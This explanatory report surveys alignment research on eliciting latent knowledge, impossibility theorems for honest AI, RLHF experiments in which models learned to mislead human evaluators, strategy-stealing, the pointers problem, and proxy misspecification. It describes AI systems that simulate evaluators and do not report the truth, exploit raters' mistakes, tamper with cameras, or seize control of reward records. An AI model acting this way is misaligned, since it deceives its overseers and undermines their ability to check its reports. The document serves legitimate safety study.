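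Two kinds of reporter would match the training labels perfectly. The honest one, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts the predictor's values into values for the human variables and reads the answer from those. The evaluation simulator, or "human simulator", takes only the plan and the video from the predictor and predicts what a person who saw them would conclude. The two agree wherever people understand the situation. If the diamond is stolen but the plan makes the video look normal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

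A single wrong label would favor the simulator over the honest reporter, because only the simulator reproduces the mistake. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains this with superstitions. Developers want a language model to stop answering that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so they train it on a long list of answers labeled right or wrong. If every label is right, "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner thinks is true" both fit the list, which gives no reason to prefer either rule. If one label is wrong, only the second rule fits.

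Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not reason with a tidy Bayes net. They reply that some predictor could, and that they want a training method that works for any predictor. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train. Requiring a method to work for any predictor is fair if people would rely on it with very capable systems. But this argument does not show that training on easy cases usually produces a simulator, and Christiano and colleagues accept that in practice it might not.

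### Better labels make better simulators

If the labels contain only what an onlooker would conclude, developers could look for labels that are right where an onlooker would be wrong. One way is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An onlooker who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing, so a reporter that simulates the onlooker gives the wrong answer and loses reward. But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws, and it would be right in all of these cases. It would still miss an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about.

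AI assistants could help people learn such physics, but Christiano and colleagues see a difficulty even if the assistants are honest. A network may acquire some knowledge through training with far less computation than people would need to reach it by any process of research and explanation. For instance, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the folded shape. People could then keep up with the predictor only by using far more computation than it needed, so the method would not be competitive.

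A more speculative idea is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would make their predictions most accurate. But the most accurate picture may not include the concepts of a diamond or a robber, in which case people would predict the video very well without knowing how to label it.

Extra cameras would help protect the vault. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* favours installing them but not relying on them, partly because the owner might have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system. These measures all widen the range of cases in which the evaluator is right, but they give the honest reporter no lasting advantage, because a reporter that simulates the improved evaluator still earns a perfect score.

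*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use differences between evaluators by conditioning the model on a range of oversight quality during training, so as to draw out what it knows about an ideal evaluator once it is in use. This seems worth trying because the truth is a simple explanation of better evaluators' verdicts, and a model might find it. But the model might instead extrapolate to an extremely careful person with ordinary human concepts, who would still not know about the transistor attack, and the labels do not distinguish the two extrapolations.

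### Penalties that favour the honest reporter

Two reporters that give the same answers in training may still compute them differently. Developers could therefore add a regulariser, a penalty in the loss for some property of a model other than its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues consider several regularisers and try to describe a predictor that would defeat each one.

The honest reporter can be simpler than the simulator, because it only needs a translation for each concept, whereas the simulator has to contain people's whole picture of the world. Developers could increase this difference by training a reporter for one narrow question, so that it has very few concepts to translate. But the human picture has a fixed size, while the translation may grow with the predictor. If a predictor works with atoms or physical fields, a reporter needs a long chain of definitions before it can count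 the people in a room. Once the predictor is large enough, simulating a person is simpler. An experiment on a small network could therefore find honest answers where the same method would fail on a large one.

Rewarding speed looks more promising. The honest reporter can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason from the video again, and this saving might grow as the predictor does. But the saving only matters if the training questions require difficult reasoning that the honest reporter can avoid. A question about an encrypted message would not help, because neither reporter could answer it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* leaves open whether some dataset could give honesty a large enough advantage.

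A refinement penalises the reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late, but this can favour a reporter that only predicts what people will believe. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond, while the simulator seems to need the final video, which might contain a clue such as a torn screen in front of the camera. But suppose a skilled robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and will carry out the theft only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it has enough information to determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops once it can predict what people will believe can therefore answer sooner than an honest one.

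An honest reporter is also specific to its predictor, as a dictionary is to a language. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares testing a reporter to testing a translator of Chinese whose employer suspects him of making things up. The employer could secretly give him a recording in Klingon, and a fluent translation would show that he was inventing it. Similarly, developers could attach a reporter to many different predictors and penalise it if it still gives plausible answers. A simulator can avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers with any other. This takes extra parameters, but not many if the predictor has a short description, such as a few physical laws applied to an enormous number of atoms.

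Finally, people could compare answers about nearly identical situations, where the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions only the obvious tampering is probably simulating people. But if people penalise such patterns, a reporter can do well by predicting which patterns they would notice. The authors suspect that in some cases it could do this with little computation, but they say their argument is far from conclusive.

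These counterexamples show that each penalty fails with some conceivable predictor, but not that such predictors are common. A combination of penalties may also be harder to defeat than any one of them. Christiano and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet produced an example that cleanly captured a fundamental obstacle, if one existed. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 per cent chance that some solution works even in the worst case.

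In his original essay, he was also somewhat hopeful about gradual change. If a model's behaviour shifts only a little from one stage of training to the next, the earlier version could help check the later one. He did not know how to reconcile this with choosing the simplest model, a preference he thought important and useful.

### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues aimed to define the problem precisely enough to prove something about it. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect variables representing facts about the world, decisions, and rewards. The arrows show what influences what, and those pointing into a decision show what the system can observe when it makes that decision.

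They illustrate how feedback can go wrong with a system that reviews code. Let *Y* be whether a piece of code is correct, *D* the system's answer, and *E* a human engineer's verdict. The system receives a reward of 1 if *D* matches *E*, and 0 otherwise. *Y* affects the reward only through *E*, because the developers have no other way to learn whether the code is correct. A system is robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. As before, an honest answer is the one that the system's own representation of the world makes most probable.

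The theorem about imperfect feedback concerns mistakes that the system can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer always approves code with neat comments, even if it contains a certain kind of bug. The system can see both the comments and the bug, so it can infer that the code is probably incorrect and that the engineer will probably call it correct. Only the answer "correct" earns the reward, so every robustly capable system will give that answer, against its own best estimate. Friedl and colleagues prove that learnable mistakes in training always have this effect, so honest systems are never among the best-scoring ones. Random slips, such as sometimes pressing the wrong button, may not have this effect, because the system cannot tell when they happen and the truth may still be its best guess at the engineer's verdict.

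The theorem compares systems that score perfectly with systems that don't, but real training is less exact. If learnable mistakes affect one piece of code in a thousand, an honest system loses 0.1 per cent of the reward. Training might never correct such a small shortfall, so the theorem establishes the direction of the pressure but not its strength.

The other theorem assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes at all during training. Mistakes happen only later, when the system meets code with failures too subtle for the engineer to find. Two possible goals now matter:

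- *U* = 1 if *D* is the most probable value of *Y* given what the system observes, and 0 otherwise;
- *Ũ* = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise.

The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. In every training situation, the engineer's verdict is the truth, so *U* and *Ũ* reward the same answers and the same policies are best for both.
2. Take a system that does as well as possible on *Ũ* everywhere, including situations outside training. By step 1, it also does as well as possible on *U* in training.
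3. If the training method may output any system that scores perfectly in training, it may output this one.
4. By assumption, there is some situation outside training in which the engineer's verdict would be wrong. There the system gives the engineer's answer and not its own best estimate, so it is an evaluation simulator.

This is a special case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training.

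Economists have ways to reward honest reports of things they cannot observe. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster earns the most, on average, by stating the probabilities he believes. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain that these schemes do not solve the problem because they take a person's aims as given and arrange a real payment so that honesty serves those aims. Developers are shaping the system's aims, and they want it to keep answering honestly after training, when no payment follows. Scoring rules also require the true outcome, which developers do not have for the questions that matter here.

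### What the theorems leave open

The result about perfect feedback depends on step 3, which Friedl and colleagues call indifference. A training method is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Given this, the theorem is not very surprising, because developers may get a simulator if nothing they know rules one out. The theorem adds a proof that perfect feedback is not enough to rule one out. It does not quantify the risk, which could be one in two or one in a million.

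Ordinary training probably favours some solutions over others. It starts from a particular network and adjusts it step by step, which makes some solutions much easier to reach. The paper's abstract states the result for any feedback-based method that depends only on a system's behaviour, which is broader than what the theorem shows. Such a method could still reliably produce honest systems because of how networks learn. The theorem would not apply to developers who knew this about their method.

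Christiano's argument about M\* and BAD concerns the complexity of solutions, which the theorems do not address. If networks lean towards simple solutions, and simulating an evaluator is simpler than explaining oneself, then this bias favours simulation over honesty. If translation turns out to be simple, the bias could favour honesty instead. The theorems cannot help to decide between these cases.

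They also assume that the developers and the system share the same set of variables. This makes honest reporting easier than it would be in reality, because the system has nothing to translate. The assumption doesn't weaken the negative result, which shows that a simulator is possible even under these easier conditions. But the formal model omits a predictor whose concepts don't match human ones, the case that most concerned Christiano and colleagues. The proofs also give the evaluator a correct model of how the world works, an assumption that Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic.

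### Looking inside the system

If one cannot tell the two kinds of reporter apart by their outputs, one could look at how they work. Christiano suggested in his original essay that even a crude understanding of what a policy is doing might separate the honest reporter from the simulator, though he knew of no concrete proposal for doing this or for building it into training.

Flint drew a broader conclusion about machine learning, which he describes as a peculiar way of designing things. People define a large space of possible policies, set up a procedure that scores them, and search for one with a high score. A chopstick factory that worked like this would have one department making sticks of every shape and another returning only scores. Flint took Christiano's essay as a compelling case against this black-box approach, since an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell whether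 a system is honest. People designed aeroplanes, microwaves and railways by understanding how they would work, and he saw no reason to treat search as the only option for AI.

Christiano agreed that the success of design elsewhere is a reason for hope. But search was badly outperforming design in AI, and there was no record of competitive designs to learn from. His main reason for optimism about design was that AI systems might become the designers. He preferred to prepare for a world that relies on search, and said he would turn to design if making search safe looked hopeless enough. Flint conceded that nobody had shown the obstacles to be insurmountable.

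Another commenter objected that designing a system does not ensure that its makers will keep understanding it. If they understand every part of a system and then have it read a book, it will learn things they did not put in, and they will no longer fully understand it. Flint answered by distinguishing the search that produces a system from the searching the system does once it is running, and said that design should at least play a part in producing it. That would not remove the difficulty. Someone working on a hand-written learning algorithm replied that inaccessible information remained a very hard problem there too. Flint's case is stronger as an argument for inspecting what a system has learned, however its makers built it.

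Inspection would get around the theorem about perfect feedback, because developers who could tell the two reporters apart would no longer be indifferent between them. The two should differ internally, since a simulator's answer about the vault depends on its representation of the evaluator, while an honest reporter's answer depends on its representation of the diamond. Experimenters could alter each representation and see which one changes the answer, much as Gurnee and colleagues swapped soccer for rugby. But if developers then train the system to pass the inspection, the inspection becomes part of the training feedback, and training may produce a simulator that passes it. Developers can avoid this by keeping the inspection out of training, but then they can only use it to reject systems.

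Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI", which Friedl and colleagues cite as an attempt at a system that is honest by design. Because it is not an agent, it has no plans to conceal, which removes one motive for deception. But Friedl and colleagues hold that their results also apply to non-agentic systems. The code reviewer, for example, needs no motive to give the engineer's answer, because it has learned the wrong rule.

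Whether a Scientist AI escapes the theorems therefore depends on how it learns to answer. If people score its answers, it faces the same ambiguity as the code reviewer. It might instead learn only by fitting a model to observations, and that part of its training would then have no evaluator for it to simulate. But the SmartVault's predictor is also a model fitted to observations, and the vault's owners still need a reporter to connect the predictor's variables with the words in their questions.

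### Does human feedback teach models to convince?

Developers routinely use human judgement on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts the ratings. If evaluators' mistakes follow a learnable pattern, this training should teach the model to exploit those mistakes.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested this on question answering and programming, where they could establish the right answers independently. RLHF raised people's approval of the outputs but did not necessarily make the outputs more correct. People also became worse at judging them:

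| Task | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance, since random guessing between "correct" and "incorrect" would be wrong half the time. Much of the change came from evaluators accepting wrong outputs. In question answering, they were also more often completely confident when they did so. Models trained on a reward without the same flaws misled people far less often when their outputs were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

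This is good evidence for the pressure that the theorem about learnable mistakes describes, but weaker evidence about latent knowledge. A model could learn to write persuasive arguments without representing the right answer anywhere, and Wen and colleagues' error rates would look the same. Showing that the models had become evaluation simulators would also require evidence that they held a better answer than the one they gave.

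*Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al., 2025) comes closer to this question. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as statements made without regard to whether they are true, and introduces a Bullshit Index to measure a model's indifference to truth. It distinguishes four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. The tests include 2,400 scenarios with 100 AI assistants. RLHF made bullshit significantly worse, and having models reason in writing before they answered increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular.

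One would expect an evaluation simulator to be roughly indifferent to truth on questions its evaluator cannot check, since its answers there depend on the evaluator's beliefs and not its own. But indifference to truth is not the same as simulating an evaluator, because a simulator tracks the truth closely on questions the evaluator can check, while a model with a habit of empty rhetoric might not. The forms of bullshit that Liang and colleagues describe could also come from imitating advertisements and political speeches, and RLHF could have strengthened that existing habit.

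A more recent experiment found no such effect from preference training. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured how far conversations with a deliberately misaligned model changed people's attitudes. Training the model on examples of persuasive text increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on preferences between responses added nothing measurable (−0.01 standard deviations), though with about 320 people in that comparison, the study could have missed an effect of around 0.2 in either direction. The study was not preregistered, and it did not test whether people came to believe something false. Still, the result suggests that preference training does not automatically make a model more persuasive, and that its effect may depend on what the model has already learned and on what people are asked to prefer.

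## Why might an aligned goal be harder to specify than an unaligned one?

An AI system may hold knowledge that nobody can get it to report honestly, whether it is aligned with people's interests or pursues something else, so this difficulty does not by itself favour either kind of goal. Christiano argued that it would hinder the aligned system more, because training a system to use its knowledge for people requires some way of telling which of its plans are good for them.

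### Copying a rival's plan

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagined a competition in which unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. Suppose the people split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep 99 per cent of the total. This argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

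Copying is easiest when the plan is to gather resources. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned one can trade in the same way and pay the profits to its owners. Other plans are harder to copy, and Christiano lists eleven ways copying could fail. An AI that does not depend on living things could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people would have no equivalent threat. An AI that starts with 1 per cent of all resources could also end up with close to 10 per cent of long-run influence if it spends everything on gaining that influence while people spend only a tenth of what they have.

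He concluded that the assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation for reasoning. He also noted that a large majority can often stop a minority without copying anything. He considered the failure of alignment itself the most important one. If people can build very capable AI but cannot choose its goals, building one is a good plan only for someone who happens to share the goals it ends up with.

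In his 2020 essay, Christiano restated the idea in terms of plans. He asked whether, for every plan A that an AI could use to bring about some outcome, there is a plan A\* that gets people what they want in the long term without putting them at a disadvantage in the short term. Even if A\* exists, people also have to recognise it. Suppose A is a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example of a goal that conflicts with human interests. If "A leads to paperclips" is accessible while "A\* leads to human flourishing" is not, developers could train a system to find plans like A but not plans like A\*.

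### Three conditions and an asymmetry

Christiano thinks inaccessible information becomes a safety problem when people care about inaccessible facts, systems that ignore such facts lose out to systems that use them, and some systems can use those facts to gain influence.

People almost certainly care about inaccessible facts. If someone cared only about living longer, and his life expectancy were accessible, he could ask an AI system which actions would extend it and then take them. But people also care about what others actually feel, about places they will never see, and about reaching moral conclusions that are correct, not just ones they believe are correct.

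To show why ignoring inaccessible facts would be harmful, Christiano imagines a company run entirely on A/B tests, showing two versions of something to different customers and keeping the one that scores better. It would deplete everything its tests could not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, customers and regulators would turn against it, and it would do no useful research and be unable to hire. Christiano calls the example an intuition pump, and it is not evidence about real firms. It makes it plausible that judgement adds a great deal to checkable measurements, but does not show how much.

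Without a system that meets the third condition, people would only miss an opportunity, since nobody else would exploit what they could not. The danger comes from systems whose long-term goal is accessible. Christiano's example is total reward over the next 50 years, which might become accessible by transfer from total reward over the next 50 minutes.

To train a system to pursue a goal, the goal has to be accessible, but the knowledge the system uses to pursue it does not. Suppose a system learns to forecast its own reward. It can use whatever it has worked out about markets, politics and its owners without ever putting that knowledge into words, because developers can check the forecast against the reward that arrives. To pursue human flourishing in the same way, the system would need to train on a record of how much people had flourished, and no such record exists.

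This leads to what Christiano calls the key asymmetry. Alignment seems to need one particular quantity to be accessible, while danger needs only some quantity that rewards gaining influence. For illustration, suppose there are 50 possible long-term goals and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being accessible. The chance that people's own goal is accessible is 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 50 is accessible is

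1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

Assuming that the accessibility of each goal is independent of the others favors the argument. If models do not transfer at all from minutes to decades, most long-term goals will be inaccessible for the same reason, and the two probabilities will be much closer. The asymmetry also concerns which goals a system could pursue, not which it is likely to pursue. Someone still has to build a system that pursues an accessible goal, or training has to produce one by accident, and Christiano leaves both possibilities for a separate discussion.

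### What people value is in their own picture of the world

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) helps explain why nobody can simply record how much people flourish. Suppose an AI system tries to learn what a man wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. One of these worlds contains a genocide. If the pictures don't show it, he won't notice, and he may rank that world as highly as the others. If he sees mass graves in pictures of news broadcasts and ranks those worlds low, the system may learn that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

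Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner who has a causal model of the world and chooses the action *a* with the highest

E[*u*(*X*) | *a*],

the utility *u* that the person expects to result from *a*. Here *X* stands for variables in the person's own model, and most of them are latent, which means that the person infers them and does not observe them. Human eyes register light, but people value things like trees, cars and other people. They also care about how these things really are, and not only about their own estimates. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, and never find out.

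The AI system has its own model of the world, with different and probably better variables. It may predict badly if it adopts the person's model, but the variables in *X* may not exist in its own. For example, a person who values the happiness of ghosts has a goal that refers to nothing. A concept like "tree" should cause less trouble, because it picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise it. The pointers problem is to work out which of a person's variables correspond to something outside the person's head, and to what.

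This resembles the problem of the SmartVault's reporter, which has to translate between the predictor's variables and the variables the diamond's owners use. But a reporter only has to answer questions, while a goal has to keep its meaning in every plan the system considers, including plans no person would think of.

Wentworth also considers asking people to rank actions instead of pictures. People would have to predict all of an action's consequences, which they lack the time and accuracy to do. Some actions may not fit their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern thinker's.

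### Behaviour does not settle what someone wants

An AI system could also try to infer people's values from what they do. Behaviour reveals only some of those values, since people can care about strangers their choices will never affect. Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls predicting the rest from this limited sample the value generalization problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify an ambiguity that would remain even if the system knew what a person would do in every situation.

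A person can be modeled as a pair of a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy π, and any pair for which *p*(*R*) = π explains it perfectly. Every possible reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π.

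Suppose a man eats cake every evening. Several strange explanations fit this and everything else he does:

- He wants nothing, and his planner would produce the same behaviour whatever he wanted.
- He wants to do exactly what he does in each situation, and he is perfectly rational.
- He wants to avoid exactly what he does in each situation, and he always picks the worst option by his own standards.

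Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simpler explanations does not help to rule these out. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given the simplest pair (*p*, *R*) that explains the man's behaviour, a short additional program can apply *p* to *R* to get π, and another can turn π into any of the explanations above. Each of them is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation.

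Simplicity cannot even distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

If a man's behavior can be sensibly explained by saying that he loves cake and plans fairly well, then it can be explained equally well, and about as simply, by saying that he hates cake and consistently chooses actions that work against what he wants.

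The proofs assume a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible account is more complex than the strange ones, though they argue for this without proving it. A sensible planner has to include the details of human bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a description of behaviour does not determine which planner is the sensible one.

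Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share such assumptions, and a system might need only a few of them to infer the rest. This makes the task less hopeless than the theorem alone might suggest. However, a developer who wants a system to maximise its recorded reward does not have to infer anyone's motives.

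### Leaving out part of what matters

Developers might write down only the part of their values they can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compare designing a reward to designing a contract, since both have to turn someone's intentions into something that can be implemented. Economists have long recognised that contracts leave things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), work out when such omissions from an AI's objective are harmful.

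In the model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, which one can think of as goods. A function *U* gives the utility of each state *s* and increases with every good. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are feasible, where *C* also increases with every good. Each good has a minimum level. People give a robot a proxy that increases with some of the goods and does not depend on the rest. The robot then keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

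If this process settles at a final state, every good omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a good that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose people have a budget of 10 to divide between four goods, that no good can fall below 0, and that an amount *s* of any good is worth √*s*. If the proxy is the total worth of the goods it includes, the robot divides the budget equally between those goods:

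| Goods in the proxy | Amount of each | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.50 | 6.32 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 5.48 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Whether people lose by using the robot depends on what they had at the start. Suppose they have 4 units each of two goods and 1 unit each of two others, worth 6 in total, and the proxy includes only the two scarce goods. As the robot shifts resources towards the scarce goods, the total value rises to 6.32 when all four are equal, then falls to 4.47 when the omitted goods are gone, while the proxy keeps rising. This is a Goodhart failure, in which a proxy stops tracking its target because a system optimises it. But if all 10 units had started in one omitted good, people would have gained from the same proxy, because their starting value would have been only 3.16.

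Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show a similar rise and fall for a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, total utility eventually falls below its initial level.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The floor of at least one omitted good must be low enough, and any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact.) The loss in the square-root example is bounded because its goods cannot fall below 0. Suppose instead that goods can fall below 0, as trust arguably can, and that an amount *s* is worth −*e*^(−*s*), so that each further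 unit lost lowers utility by more. An equal split of the budget then gives a utility of −0.33. A proxy that omits two goods gives −297 if the floor is −5, and about −44,000 if it is −10.

The theorem holds whatever optimisation method the robot uses, but it depends on a fixed proxy and on optimisation that continues indefinitely. It also assumes that goods compete, so that reducing an omitted good always allows more of an included one. This excludes goods that help to produce one another, which are central to Christiano's example. A company that loses its customers' goodwill will eventually lose revenue too. A system that maximised revenue over several decades, and understood goodwill, would protect it even if the objective omitted it.

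In the theorem, then, people lose something they value while the proxy keeps rising, whereas the company does badly even by its own measure because it cannot tell what its future results depend on. Christiano's argument about competition requires a loss like the company's, which the theorem does not establish.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could keep all the omitted goods constant, in which case any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody has a full list of those goods. Alternatively, people could keep updating the proxy. If the robot wastes nothing, they should include the goods for which

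(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

is highest, which roughly means those that add the most utility for the resources they use. Small improvements in the proxy are then real improvements as well. In the square-root example, the right goods to include are the scarcest ones, and people have to choose again before the robot overshoots. To do so, they need to know how much of each good they have. If some of those amounts are inaccessible, they will not know when to intervene.

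### Is a paperclip count any easier to specify?

Christiano's contrast between paperclips and flourishing is less clear than it appears, because a paperclip is also a latent variable, which people infer from what they see. If developers train a system on paperclip counts from factory cameras, it may learn to show the cameras pictures of paperclips. Wentworth says the conceptual difficulty lies in the "pointers", not the "values". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, holds a similar view. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), quotes him as saying that most of the alignment problem is about "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all".

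This objection seems correct about deliberate design. Goals defined by a recorded signal, such as total reward (Christiano's own example), are clearly easier to specify. Goals about the state of the world are harder, whether they concern paperclips or people. People also disagree about what flourishing is, which makes it harder to specify than paperclips, but the designer of a paperclip maximiser would still have to solve much of the same problem.

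The objection narrows the asymmetry but does not remove it. One signal-based goal is enough to create a danger if influence helps to achieve it. Reward is probably such a goal, since a system that wants a high total reward over 50 years has a reason to control whatever records the total.

A system can also acquire an unaligned goal without anyone specifying it. Christiano suggests that models might learn to predict quantities that happen to be natural in their internal representation. He also expects that a model that can plan will probably use that ability somehow in situations very unlike its training. A goal that arose this way could be latent, and no one would need to check whether the system was achieving it. This argument is more speculative than the one about reward, because a system outside its training conditions might instead behave incoherently, which would make it a weak competitor.

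### Could people ask for influence instead?

People might avoid having to specify their final values by asking AI systems for flexible influence, which is useful for almost any purpose. A commenter on Christiano's 2020 essay proposed measuring it by "average optimal value". For a situation *s*, this is

the average, over many goals *g*, of *V*\*_g(*s*),

where *V*\*_g(*s*) is how well a person could achieve *g* from *s* by acting as well as possible. Someone who is in a good position to paint houses blue is probably also in a good position to pursue what he really values. A system that raised this average would then help him without knowing what that is.

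The commenter admitted that average optimal value is itself inaccessible, though less so than a person's moral values. Nobody can observe how well someone would have done at a goal he never pursued. Christiano agreed that access to this quantity would be real progress, but he doubted that it covers everything people need, such as the ability to deliberate without interference. He added that the result depends on the mixture of goals in the average.

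The weights in the mixture can change which plan a system chooses. Suppose plan X would let a person achieve 8 out of 10 on each of three goals, while plan Y would let him achieve 10, 10 and 1. With equal weights, X scores 8 and Y scores 7. If the first two goals have weights of 45 per cent each and the third has 10 per cent, Y scores 9.1 and X still scores 8. A system using those weights would choose Y, and a person who turned out to want only the third goal would get 1 out of 10 instead of 8.

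Wei Dai raised a related difficulty in the discussion under *The strategy-stealing assumption*. An AI system that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes. One of those mistakes may be failing to understand a rival's subtle plan, which would leave the user unable to copy it. Christiano replied that he meant the preferences a user would have on reflection. He added that the deployed system would learn how to value resources from an even smarter AI, whose judgements would reflect everything unaligned systems know about which resources are useful.

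That reply relies on getting the smarter AI's knowledge into a form that can guide the deployed system. In the later discussion of inaccessible information, Christiano accepted that preferences on reflection may be inaccessible too. They depend on how good a situation really is, which in turn depends on which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether anyone is manipulating the user.

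Asking for influence still makes the task easier, because people do not have to decide now what a good future would be, and some of the results will be visible within a year. But a system can achieve a visible gain by causing a loss that people do not notice. If it alienates an important ally to win a contract, it will seem to have increased its owner's influence until the owner needs that ally.

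### Do language models already know what people value?

Older discussions of alignment often feature a machine that follows instructions literally. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, had made this worry much less serious, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant.

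Barnett expected MIRI's researchers to reply that they had always thought capable AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. He accepted that GPT-4 might not care, but claimed that it did more than understand. A system that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 stated its judgements in a form people could use. He thought developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and treat its answers as a value function about as reliable as an average person.

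In this report's terms, Barnett claims that ordinary moral judgements have become accessible. This seems largely right, and it removes a difficulty that once looked serious. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people explain one another's motives, so they can pick up many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour alone does not reveal.

But a judgement about an outcome is only as good as the description it is based on. A language model would agree with the SmartVault's owners that the diamond should stay in the vault, but it would approve of the theft if it received only the misleading video or an evaluation simulator's report. Barnett's argument therefore addresses the values in Wentworth's problem but does not address most of the pointers.

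Making a system pursue values is a separate task from making it able to describe them. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* grants that GPT-4 typically carries out instructions as its users intend, but adds that this might stop once a system is powerful enough to get better feedback by deceiving its raters. Because this prediction is about more capable systems, GPT-4's good behaviour is only weak evidence against it.

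The values that a system understands and pursues must also lead to good outcomes when the system optimises for them. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up to Wentworth's post, argues that an approximate value function is almost never good enough, because a system that searches for options people rate highly may find options that only look good.

How much this matters depends on the errors. Suppose each plan's score is its true merit plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. On average, half of the winning plan's score is error, but the plan is still better than most, and searching through more plans helps. Optimisation becomes harmful if extreme errors are much more common than extreme merits, or if the system can design plans to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. An average person's judgement may therefore be good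 enough for choosing between ten ordinary plans but not among billions of strange ones.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, developers may be able to select a character who already has human values instead of building those values into a system from nothing.

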